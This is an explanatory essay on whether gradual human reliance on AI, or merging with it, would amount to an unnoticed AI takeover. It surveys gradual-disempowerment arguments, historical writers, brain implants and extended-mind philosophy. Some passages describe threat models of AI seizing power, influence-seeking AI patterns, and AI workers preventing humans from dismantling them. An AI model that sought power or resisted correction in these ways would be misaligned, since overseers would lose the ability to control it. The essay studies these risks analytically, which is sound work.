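# Would a gradual merger of human and machine intelligence be an unnoticed AI takeover?

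## What is meant by a merger, a takeover and a gradual loss of control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power and humanity loses it. Most discussion concerns machines that seize power fairly quickly. Some writers instead expect a gradual change, in which people rely on AI for more and more of their thinking and decisions, or physically join their minds to it, until human choices no longer steer events. People disagree about whether this would be a takeover.

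Suppose a baker asks a chatbot whether to change flour suppliers, reads the answer, calls two mills and then decides. Over the next year the baker also asks about prices, staff and the lease. The advice mostly turns out well, so the baker stops calling anyone and just follows it. Later the baker gives the chatbot access to the shop's email and bank account, and it orders the flour by itself. The baker can still overrule it but has not done so for months, and would now have trouble explaining why the shop uses its current supplier.

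The baker's *reliance* on the system has grown, where reliance is the share of a person's or institution's behaviour that follows an AI's advice. Nobody has seized the bakery, and it isn't clear that the baker is worse off, since the bread may be cheaper and the baker may have evenings free. But the baker and the system now form a human-machine pair, and it is no longer easy to tell which of the two runs the shop.

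### Three kinds of merger

A merger, in the broad sense, is any joining of human and machine thinking. It can happen in three quite different ways, and people arguing about merging often shift from one to another.

The most literal way to merge is through an implant. A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The hope that people could keep pace with AI by merging with it depends mainly on interfaces far better than any yet built. So does the worry that, in a combined mind, the machine part would keep growing until the human part hardly mattered.

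Merging through habitual reliance requires no surgery, as in the baker's case. In *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, names electrodes as one route and close friendship with a chatbot as another. Questions about reliance include whether advice alone can shift control, whether people would notice the shift, and who controls a human-machine pair.

Institutions can also merge with AI. This happens when a tax office, a bank or an army makes its decisions through an AI system and its staff mostly just approve them. The theory of *gradual disempowerment* depends more on this kind of merger than on individuals merging with AI. It predicts that humans will lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a coordinated grab for power. Proposals for a *handover*, a knowing decision to let AI systems direct society,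 are also about institutions. Whether people could take back control is mostly a question about institutions too, because a ministry that has let its experienced staff go would find it harder to stop relying on AI than a baker who can start telephoning mills again.

Evidence about one kind of merger often has no bearing on the others. Even if implants that carry thoughts are fifty years away, a tax office can still hand its decisions to software next spring.

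### Losing control with and without a seizure

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "takeover" to mean "AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so". Power here means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money. The argument for expecting a takeover is that some AI systems will probably pursue goals and may seek power because it is useful for nearly any goal. If they are capable and numerous enough, they may get it. Bales takes this argument seriously but does not quite believe it, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

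Bales also describes, but sets aside, the possibility that people might use AI in so many settings that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand or meaningfully shape. This would also disempower humanity, but it would not be a takeover in Bales's sense, because it could happen without any AI system trying to take power. A historian could say when a seizure of power happened and who was responsible, but after a gradual loss could say only that people decided most things in one decade and few in a later one. Whether this difference should determine what we call a takeover depends partly on what power is, and philosophers disagree about that.

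A seizure of power and a gradual loss of control overlap more than their definitions suggest. In the seizure scenario, AI systems succeed partly because people have already put them in charge of much of the economy and the armed forces. A long period of willing delegation could therefore end in a seizure, or it could continue without one.

The two stories also differ in the role of *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what people want. A seizure requires badly aligned systems. As Bales reports, those who fear one point out that nobody has solved the technical problem of making sure an AI system's goals are good. It's much less obvious that a gradual loss of control requires bad alignment, since the baker's chatbot may always have given sound advice.

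### The idea before modern AI

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, later known for the novel *Erewhon*. The letter describes a loss of human control that is slow, comfortable and perhaps irreversible. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, with humans as the breeders who improve each generation and so produce their own successors. Machines gain ground "day by day", without a battle, as more people spend their lives tending them. Humans end up in the position of horses and dogs, kindly treated and probably better off than before. Butler then calls for the destruction of every machine, and argues that if readers object that this is impossible, their objection proves that the servitude has already begun and that they have acquiesced in it. It is hard to judge how much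 of this he meant, since he also looks forward to courtship between steam engines.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up Butler's prediction a century later and described how it could come true. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common reassurance that a machine can do only what its maker put into it. He cited a program that learned to play checkers and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought the greater danger was speed, because people who could in principle understand and correct a machine might not understand it until long after the correction would have mattered.

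An off switch does not remove this problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he no longer senses his body's position. Closer to the baker's case is Wiener's comparison with slavery. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that the two do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have directed a duller Roman master. The same article states an early version of the alignment problem, that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one "which we really desire". Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouses with bottles nobody will buy.

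Writing two months before Wiener, J. C. R. Licklider looked forward to a close coupling of people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes relationships like that of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He even chose which problems to attempt by how much clerical work they involved. A computer could do that work, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

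Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. He saw the partnership as an interim stage that might last ten years or five hundred. He also expected human and machine contributions to blend so completely in many tasks that an analyst could hardly separate them. The same difficulty arises in working out who runs the bakery.

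Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wide public with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in which he traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The essay reprints a passage that Joy found in a book by Kurzweil and discovered was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician turned bomber. Kaczynski argues that people would drift into such dependence on machines that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, and that by then switching them off would amount to suicide. He denies both that people would willingly give machines power and that machines would seize it. Butler had already described the slow drift, and Wiener had explained why correction comes late. The present debate still depends on Kaczynski's distinction between drifting into dependence and either giving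 up power or having it seized.

### How far each kind had gone by late 2026

Implants have gone the least far. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, defines a brain-computer interface as any electronic system through which a person's brain signals operate a computer, robot or other machine, which includes headsets as well as implants. Casey Harrell, a man with the paralysing disease ALS, has one of the most advanced devices. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* explains that electrodes across his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls speech and other movement, pick up its activity as he tries to talk. Software trained on such signals turns them into phonemes, the sound units of speech, and a computer plays the result in a copy of his old voice. He can correct the words with an eye tracker before the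 computer plays them, according to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*.

Very few people have an implanted brain–computer interface. One review of trials from 1998 to the end of 2023 counted 67 volunteers, and The Executive Brief quotes a current estimate of around 150 from Mariska Vansteensel, a researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht. A systematic review of published studies, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, found 80. Elon Musk's company Neuralink says more than 30 people have its implant.

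Brain implants are beginning to move from research into medical use. Platt (2026), in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*, reports that in March 2026 China cleared for sale an implant made by Neuracle, the first of its kind to reach routine clinical use anywhere. In November US regulators let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support a request to market a device, though Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains investigational.

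All these devices send commands outward, from a patient's intended movement to a cursor or a loudspeaker. In *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE* magazine, Vance asks whether Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, portends a future in which humans and machines become one; the implant lets him move a cursor by thought. Deep brain stimulators, which more than 200,000 people have received according to k4i's *Neural Implants*, do send signals inward, but they treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy and don't convey advice. Nobody yet has an implant that takes part in their reasoning.

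Surveys suggest that many people rely on AI, at least if asking it for help is a sign of reliance. A Pew Research Center survey found that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots and one in ten turns to them for emotional support or advice, a share that doubles among those under 30 (summarised in O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI as a secret confidant*). Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 82 per cent had used AI to look something up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion (reported in Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A survey in 11 countries by the organisation Young Life found that over a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of those who had one said they opened up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members (reported in Crossmap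 News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

These figures are easy to overinterpret, partly because AI use is uneven. Almost 40 per cent of the young Brazilians in Gallup's sample used AI daily, compared with only 20 per cent of those in the United States, Canada and Britain, where nearly half had used it at most a few times in the past month, as Gault notes. The surveys also count people who ask AI, but reliance depends on how often they then do what it recommends, which none of these figures measure.

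Institutions are even harder to count, because an office that consults a model looks much like one that always follows its output. By 1960 the American air-defence network SAGE was already suggesting courses of action to its operators, and Licklider observed that in some large control systems the remaining people mainly did jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare-benefit claims for checking. An official reviewed each claim with a high score, but the model gave no reason for the score. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Albania's prime minister went further, at least in title, when he named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025.

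If people came to depend on AI in these ways, one convenient step at a time and without anyone seizing control, would AI have taken over unnoticed? Those who fear gradual disempowerment think humanity could lose control this way. Advocates of merging reply that joining with AI is how people stay in charge, while their critics argue that the human part of the union would slowly drop out. Sceptics doubt that a loss of control on that scale could happen gradually or pass unnoticed. Others would hand control to AI on purpose, and they don't consider a handover that humanity understood and chose to be a takeover.

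## The view that control can be lost through many small replacements

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people. AI could end that dependence one job at a time, even if each machine does just the job its owner bought it for, and these institutions might then stop serving people well.

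The baker's suppliers are a small example of this. The mill's owners make flour to the baker's taste because they want the baker's orders. Once the chatbot places the orders, they gain more by meeting the chatbot's criteria. They can make this change without any ill will toward the baker, who may never hear of it.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that the large systems people live in, such as governments and markets, are already fairly well aligned. This doesn't imply that markets are fair or that states always serve their citizens, and the authors stress that nothing guarantees even this degree of alignment.

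Their second claim is that people keep these systems aligned in two ways. People have explicit influence when they steer the systems on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence because the systems need their labour and thought. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep most of its population healthy and more or less willing, whatever its leaders think of them. An official who finds an order monstrous can refuse it or carry it out slowly. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

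The third claim is that both kinds of influence shrink as the systems come to need less human labour and thought. Implicit influence shrinks first, more or less by definition. Explicit influence shrinks too, since a strike costs an employer little if machines can do the work, and a boycott by people with no income costs a business nothing. The systems' output might then drift away from what people want.

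Fourth, AI would act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. A platform that earns money from attention already has a reason to make its content addictive, but its human designers are limited by skill, time and sometimes scruples. Fifth, the systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. For example, a company can use its wealth to shape regulation and then grow richer under the new rules.

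The sixth claim, the conclusion, is that if several of these systems drift at once, humans will probably end up disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the worst case, people could not secure what they need to stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

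The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Few people would deny that citizens have both kinds of influence, or that companies lobby, but it is much less clear how well explicit influence would survive alone. Retired people are weak evidence that votes, savings and spending would be enough if hardly anyone worked. Institutions still look after them although they do little paid work, but they live in a society that still runs on human labour, among workers who expect to retire one day.

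### The economy

Human wants and human work currently drive most economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP and labour's share at around 60 per cent. In their example, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas provide coffee to a customer they have never met, mostly out of self-interest, because the customer can pay. The customer has money mainly because he or she can do something useful too. If AI does the useful things, money stops going mainly to workers, and in time businesses have less reason to make coffee.

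Earlier machines did not break this circle. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate, and those who lost one kind of task moved to more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ because it could compete across nearly all thinking work, including the work people would otherwise move to. This prediction would be wrong if some large class of valuable work stayed beyond AI's reach or if customers kept insisting on humans.

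"Gradual Disempowerment" gives several reasons why firms would find it reasonable to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may eventually go out of business. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for human workers, with few equivalents for AI. And once workers expect a machine to do a job soon, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the machine more necessary when it comes.

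Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps richer than ever, while their share of economic influence shrinks. They might live on investments or a basic income as AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to build. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by standard measures. AI operations might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things that only humans want. Entertainment could still be nearly free, because AI thinking would cost little.

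A relative loss could turn into an absolute one with little warning. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh. As the fraction of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed period, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, and machines learn to do them one after another. At first, machines make some tasks cheap while the tasks people still do limit output, so an hour of human work becomes more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. By the time machines can do nine of the ten, far more workers are competing for the last task than it requires, and their pay falls towards the cost of a machine. The model's curve illustrates this possibility but does not predict when, or whether, it will happen.

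Economic history offers some support for the rising part of the curve. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from a simple identity:

wage = labour share × output per hour of work

If an hour of work yields $100 of output and workers receive 60 per cent of it, the wage is $60. Suppose automation raises output to $150 an hour and cuts the workers' share to 50 per cent. The wage still rises, to $75. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States a 1 per cent fall in the labour share has gone with a wage gain of about 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They assume competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall if the share drops because firms exploit market power.

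The identity also implies that wages eventually fall as the labour share approaches zero, because a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, however large the output. Wages must therefore peak somewhere between today's share and zero. Autor and Kausik estimate that automation still raises pay in all twelve industrial countries they studied. They show that where the peak falls depends on the amount of capital per hour of labour, which changes over time. Workers whose pay rises every year can infer that the peak has not yet come, but not how near it is. A government that judged the transition by wages and growth could therefore see only good news while people were losing their importance to the economy.

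### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat these as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, like a good recipe or a way of settling disputes. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts, which has limited the damage, because an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

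AI can write cultural material, pass it on, and be its audience. The argument's best example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

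Societies slowly learned to distrust mass spam and crude propaganda, and they will need similar defences against persuasive bots and artificial partners. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that these defences may always arrive late if AI systems can generate and test new variants far faster than people can learn to resist them. People also have reasons not to resist, since affection and patience are scarce and an AI companion can supply both without limit.

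The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and a wider reach than ever, and their traditions are in some ways flourishing, but those traditions are marginal in the surrounding states. Human culture as a whole might likewise stay lively but have little influence on society's direction. Under absolute disempowerment, a belief system could survive on AI support alone, so its need for human support would no longer limit how badly it could treat people.

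This is the most speculative part of the case. Sydney is one anecdote, and Microsoft's users shared it because they found it interesting. Commercial developers now usually adjust their products to prevent the pattern, which suggests that people can still reject a cultural variant they dislike.

### The state

Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's work on how European states developed. Rulers needed taxes, labour and soldiers from their people, and this pushed them towards more responsive institutions. A state has a reason to build schools if it wants an educated workforce, and to extend political rights if it wants a motivated army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

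AI could reduce each of these needs. If AI systems do most of the work, the government can fund itself by taxing the profits and depend less on the prosperity of ordinary people. Governments also have to be careful with the population because soldiers and police officers come from it and can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force would have no family ties to the protesters. Better surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they start. AI systems might draft and interpret laws so complicated that a citizen would need another AI system to deal with them.

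Little of this would look like a coup, because elections would continue and politicians would still sign the laws. But they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Crime and petty corruption could fall, and public services could improve. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, officials or the systems that replace them come to treat human involvement as a source of delay and error, and the state pursues its own survival at its citizens' expense.

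The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from *rentier states*, whose governments live on income from oil or similar sources. These governments need less tax from their citizens, citizens participate less in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Autor and Kausik raise the same worry about labour's falling share of income, and add that mineral-rich countries tend to have poor records of democratic freedom. They cite Norway as an exception, a democracy that puts its oil revenue into a fund from which most citizens plausibly benefit.

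Norway shows that oil money doesn't have to corrupt a government, at least where democratic institutions are strong before the money arrives. Its example is less reassuring about AI, because oil replaced only some of the state's income. People still staff the ministries, police and courts, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. No country has yet tested what happens when a state can do without its people in all these roles.

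*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how the change might proceed inside a government office. Managers bypass human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive compared with an AI system. Each time they do, the staff lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the system later, which makes the next bypass easier to justify. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal right to contest decisions. These figures depend on the simulation's settings rather than data from real institutions, so they are not a guide to timing.

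### Why one system might not correct another

An obvious reply is that these systems check each other. States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states. If companies stopped serving people, voters could elect a government that would force them to resume.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that harmful influence can spread between systems as easily as helpful influence. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have the same reason to influence policy and opinion, and they would have more money to do so as they replaced more workers.

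They also argue that a successful correction can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and a government taxes the profits and pays everyone a comfortable income. By most standards the policy has worked. But the government used to depend on its citizens' work, so it had to keep them productive and cooperative. Now they depend on its payments, and it could manage without them. If a later government cut the payments, citizens would have no labour to withdraw. The job of keeping the economy aligned with human interests has shifted to the state, which now has its own reasons to give citizens less attention.

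The same thing can happen with other remedies. A government that polices AI-made propaganda gains power over what its citizens read. Giving voters more direct control over the government protects them from officials, but it leaves policy more exposed to preferences that voters have picked up from AI-driven culture. Owning shares in the AI economy may be no safer than relying on a state. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

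In this example, people would depend on the goodwill of one institution, the state, whereas before they had something to bargain with. This doesn't prove that redistribution would fail, since a state might keep paying its citizens an income for centuries.

The authors ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." They mostly explain why people might fail to stop it. Firms and countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't, economic power turns into political power, and AI may give states new ways to influence what people think, which would make it harder for people to organise. All of this could happen in full view. The authors say less about whether people would notice, though they think prosperity could mask the shift and some of the harms may be hard to recognise in advance. Their argument therefore gives more support to the claim that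 people could fail to prevent a loss of control than to the claim that nobody would see it.

Nor does it show that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats losing influence and losing it permanently as separate conditions. People could remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge while having very little influence for a time. Their disempowerment becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring that influence, a condition often called *lock-in*. Dependence on AI also does not have to end in disempowerment, according to the same analysis. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene now, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

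### Earlier and neighbouring versions

Six years earlier, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had sketched a similar future in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He described a failure in two parts, rejecting the picture of a malicious system that catches its makers by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, and a slow catastrophe follows as the measurable things displace what people cared about. A police force, for example, might lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them. In the second part, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these eventually dominate and cause sudden breakdowns.

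The slow part of Christiano's scenario resembles gradual disempowerment but has a different cause. He blames the gap between a goal and its measure, which better measurement might narrow. Kulveit and colleagues think the problem would remain even with perfect measures, because nobody with power would need to care about the results. They also leave out Christiano's greedy patterns, so in their version humans can lose control without a breakdown or any AI system that seeks influence.

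In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why the change might be impossible to undo. He imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no alternative workforce, and the system they had built could stop them from dismantling it. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want the change rolled back. This last point assumes that the AI workers have preferences about their own employment, but the lack of an alternative workforce would make the change hard to undo even if they had none.

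Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues quote from a 2024 paper, is also about small harms that add up. Under this hypothesis, AI-related weaknesses in security, the economy and politics slowly converge and wear down a society's resilience, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. People may not notice the build-up, but they would notice the collapse. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, needs no trigger and may happen without any single event that people would remember.

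Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a more specific mechanism, which Kulveit and colleagues also report. Automated companies can close deals faster with each other than with firms that wait for a human signature, so they come to prefer each other as partners. Eventually they form a "production web" of companies that trade only with each other and have no commercial reason to protect people. Critch has estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that ends in extinction, though this is a personal estimate and not the output of a model.

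### Where some indicators stood in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure disempowerment as it develops. For the economy, they suggest tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the proportion of popular cultural content that AI creates and the complexity of legislation. Labour's share of GDP is among the easiest of these to track, because US statisticians have recorded it since 1947.

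The labor share has reached a record low. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, compared with 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The decline continued in the third quarter, when the share was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (FRED, 2026). By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in that quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

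Autor and Kausik report that labour's share of income fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, before chatbots were in common use. These figures are not directly comparable with the 60 per cent in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which comes from another dataset, but they cast doubt on the paper's remark that the share has stayed remarkably stable for over a century. From 1954 to 2019, Autor and Kausik find an average decline of only 0.1 per cent a year, so "stable" describes the long run better than recent decades.

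A decline that began so early must have other causes. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing overseas, followed later by automation and possibly AI. How much the AI boom adds was still an open question when Axios published *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* in August 2026. GDN Online notes that real weekly earnings were roughly flat in the first half of the year, so the share hit its record low because profits grew faster than pay, not because pay collapsed.

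Another problem is that the labour share divides income between workers and owners, and the owners are people too. A fall in it is good evidence that workers are losing ground to shareholders, but it does not show whether humans as a whole are losing ground to AI. That is presumably why Kulveit and colleagues ask for a separate AI share.

Employment data show replacement more directly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month in the records of the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed jobs fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other jobs grew by about 10 per cent. Young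 people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap had been 15 per cent in the data for July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. The declines among young workers are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright, and do not appear where they mostly use it as an aid. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

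Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP records do. If AI is responsible, the change fits the theory of small replacements fairly well. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing people, and coworkers are unlikely to notice the absence of someone who was never hired.

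## Merging as a way to keep humans in charge

Sam Altman also expects a gradual change that people will hardly notice, but he mostly welcomes it. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that people and machines had already been merging for a few years. He said phones told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought. He suggested that people had stopped talking about a "singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment. The merge looked gradual to him, and "gradual processes are hard to notice".

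Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", even though someone who feared an unnoticed takeover could have written most of that description. He reasoned that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves unless humanity destroys itself first. If the two remain separate, he argued, they will come into conflict, like two species that both want to be dominant when only one can be. He would rather have one team whose members all care about each other's well-being.

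The gradual merge Altman described could still end badly, by his own account. He guessed that humans would either work out what a successful merge looks like or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Altman thought people probably couldn't stop the process, but he hoped they could steer it, and he called for worldwide coordination to do so.

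Altman's argument also assumes that machines will want to be dominant. If Bales is right that AI will not seek power insatiably, staying separate is less dangerous than Altman supposed, so there is less reason to merge.

### Keeping up with AI

Elon Musk's case for merging is mainly about speed. His long-term goal for Neuralink is "human/AI symbiosis", which he considers "species-level important", according to Science Focus' *Your brain may not be private for much longer. Here's why*. When he presented the company's work in 2019, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a high-bandwidth interface, one that carries a lot of information per second, they could go along for the ride. People already use their phones as a kind of second memory, but they enter information slowly, mostly with their thumbs.

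Slow typing may not be the main obstacle to keeping humans in charge. Suppose the baker's chatbot compares a thousand offers from mills overnight. With an implant, the baker could tell it to look for darker flour almost instantly. But to judge the chatbot's choice, the baker would still have to understand the offers, and that might take as long as before. Wiener worried that people would understand a fast machine too late to correct it. To keep people in charge, rather than just going along with the machine, an implant would have to speed up their understanding as well as their commands.

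Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose ideas alarmed Bill Joy, expects people to do much more than keep up. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots in the brain will connect it to the cloud during the 2030s, and that people will expand their intelligence about a millionfold by 2045. If the brain stayed much the same, it would supply around a millionth of a person's thinking. Critics conclude that the human part would fade out. Kurzweil thinks the machine part will be part of us, so he does not see this as a defeat. Similarly, an adult knows far more than at age four, but we don't think of the later knowledge as having taken over the child.

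But a child's knowledge grows inside one head. Kurzweil needs a reason to count a distant computer as part of a person, when it could just as well be something the person is connected to.

### When a tool counts as part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers supplied a possible reason in *The extended mind* (1998), though they were not writing about AI. They argued that some thinking happens partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second. Choosing and pressing a button that rotates it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit.

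Clark and Chalmers also consider a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and they see no good reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull. Their general rule is that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should call it thinking wherever it happens.

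Clark and Chalmers then made a bolder claim about beliefs, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious part of their argument. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, wants to see it too, so he looks up the address and walks there. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because he uses his notebook as Inga uses her memory. If Otto had a twin with an identical brain whose notebook gave the address as 51st Street, the twin would walk there instead, and the difference between the two men's beliefs would be entirely in their notebooks.

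Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list these features of Otto's:

1. He uses it constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some time in the past.

They were unsure whether the fourth is necessary. The tool does not have to be available at every moment, since people also lose some use of their brains when they are asleep or drunk.

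In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this idea to collaboration with AI. He writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. People have long done part of their thinking with pen and paper, and they can do the same with a chatbot. If the chatbot meets the conditions, whatever it adds is an addition to the person. On this view, the baker still runs the shop, because the system that orders the flour is part of the baker.

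The baker's chatbot seems to meet the first three conditions, but it fails the fourth because it recommends mills the baker has never heard of, for reasons the baker has never considered. Otto's notebook, by contrast, contains only what Otto put in it. This difference matters if we want to know who is in charge, so a defender of merging can't drop the fourth condition and still rely on the comparison with Otto.

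The third condition is awkward too, because a tool qualifies better as part of people's minds the less they check it. The baker meets the condition only because the baker has stopped telephoning other mills to check. People who fear a gradual loss of control also worry about unchecked trust, so the same habit can count as evidence of a merger or of a loss of control.

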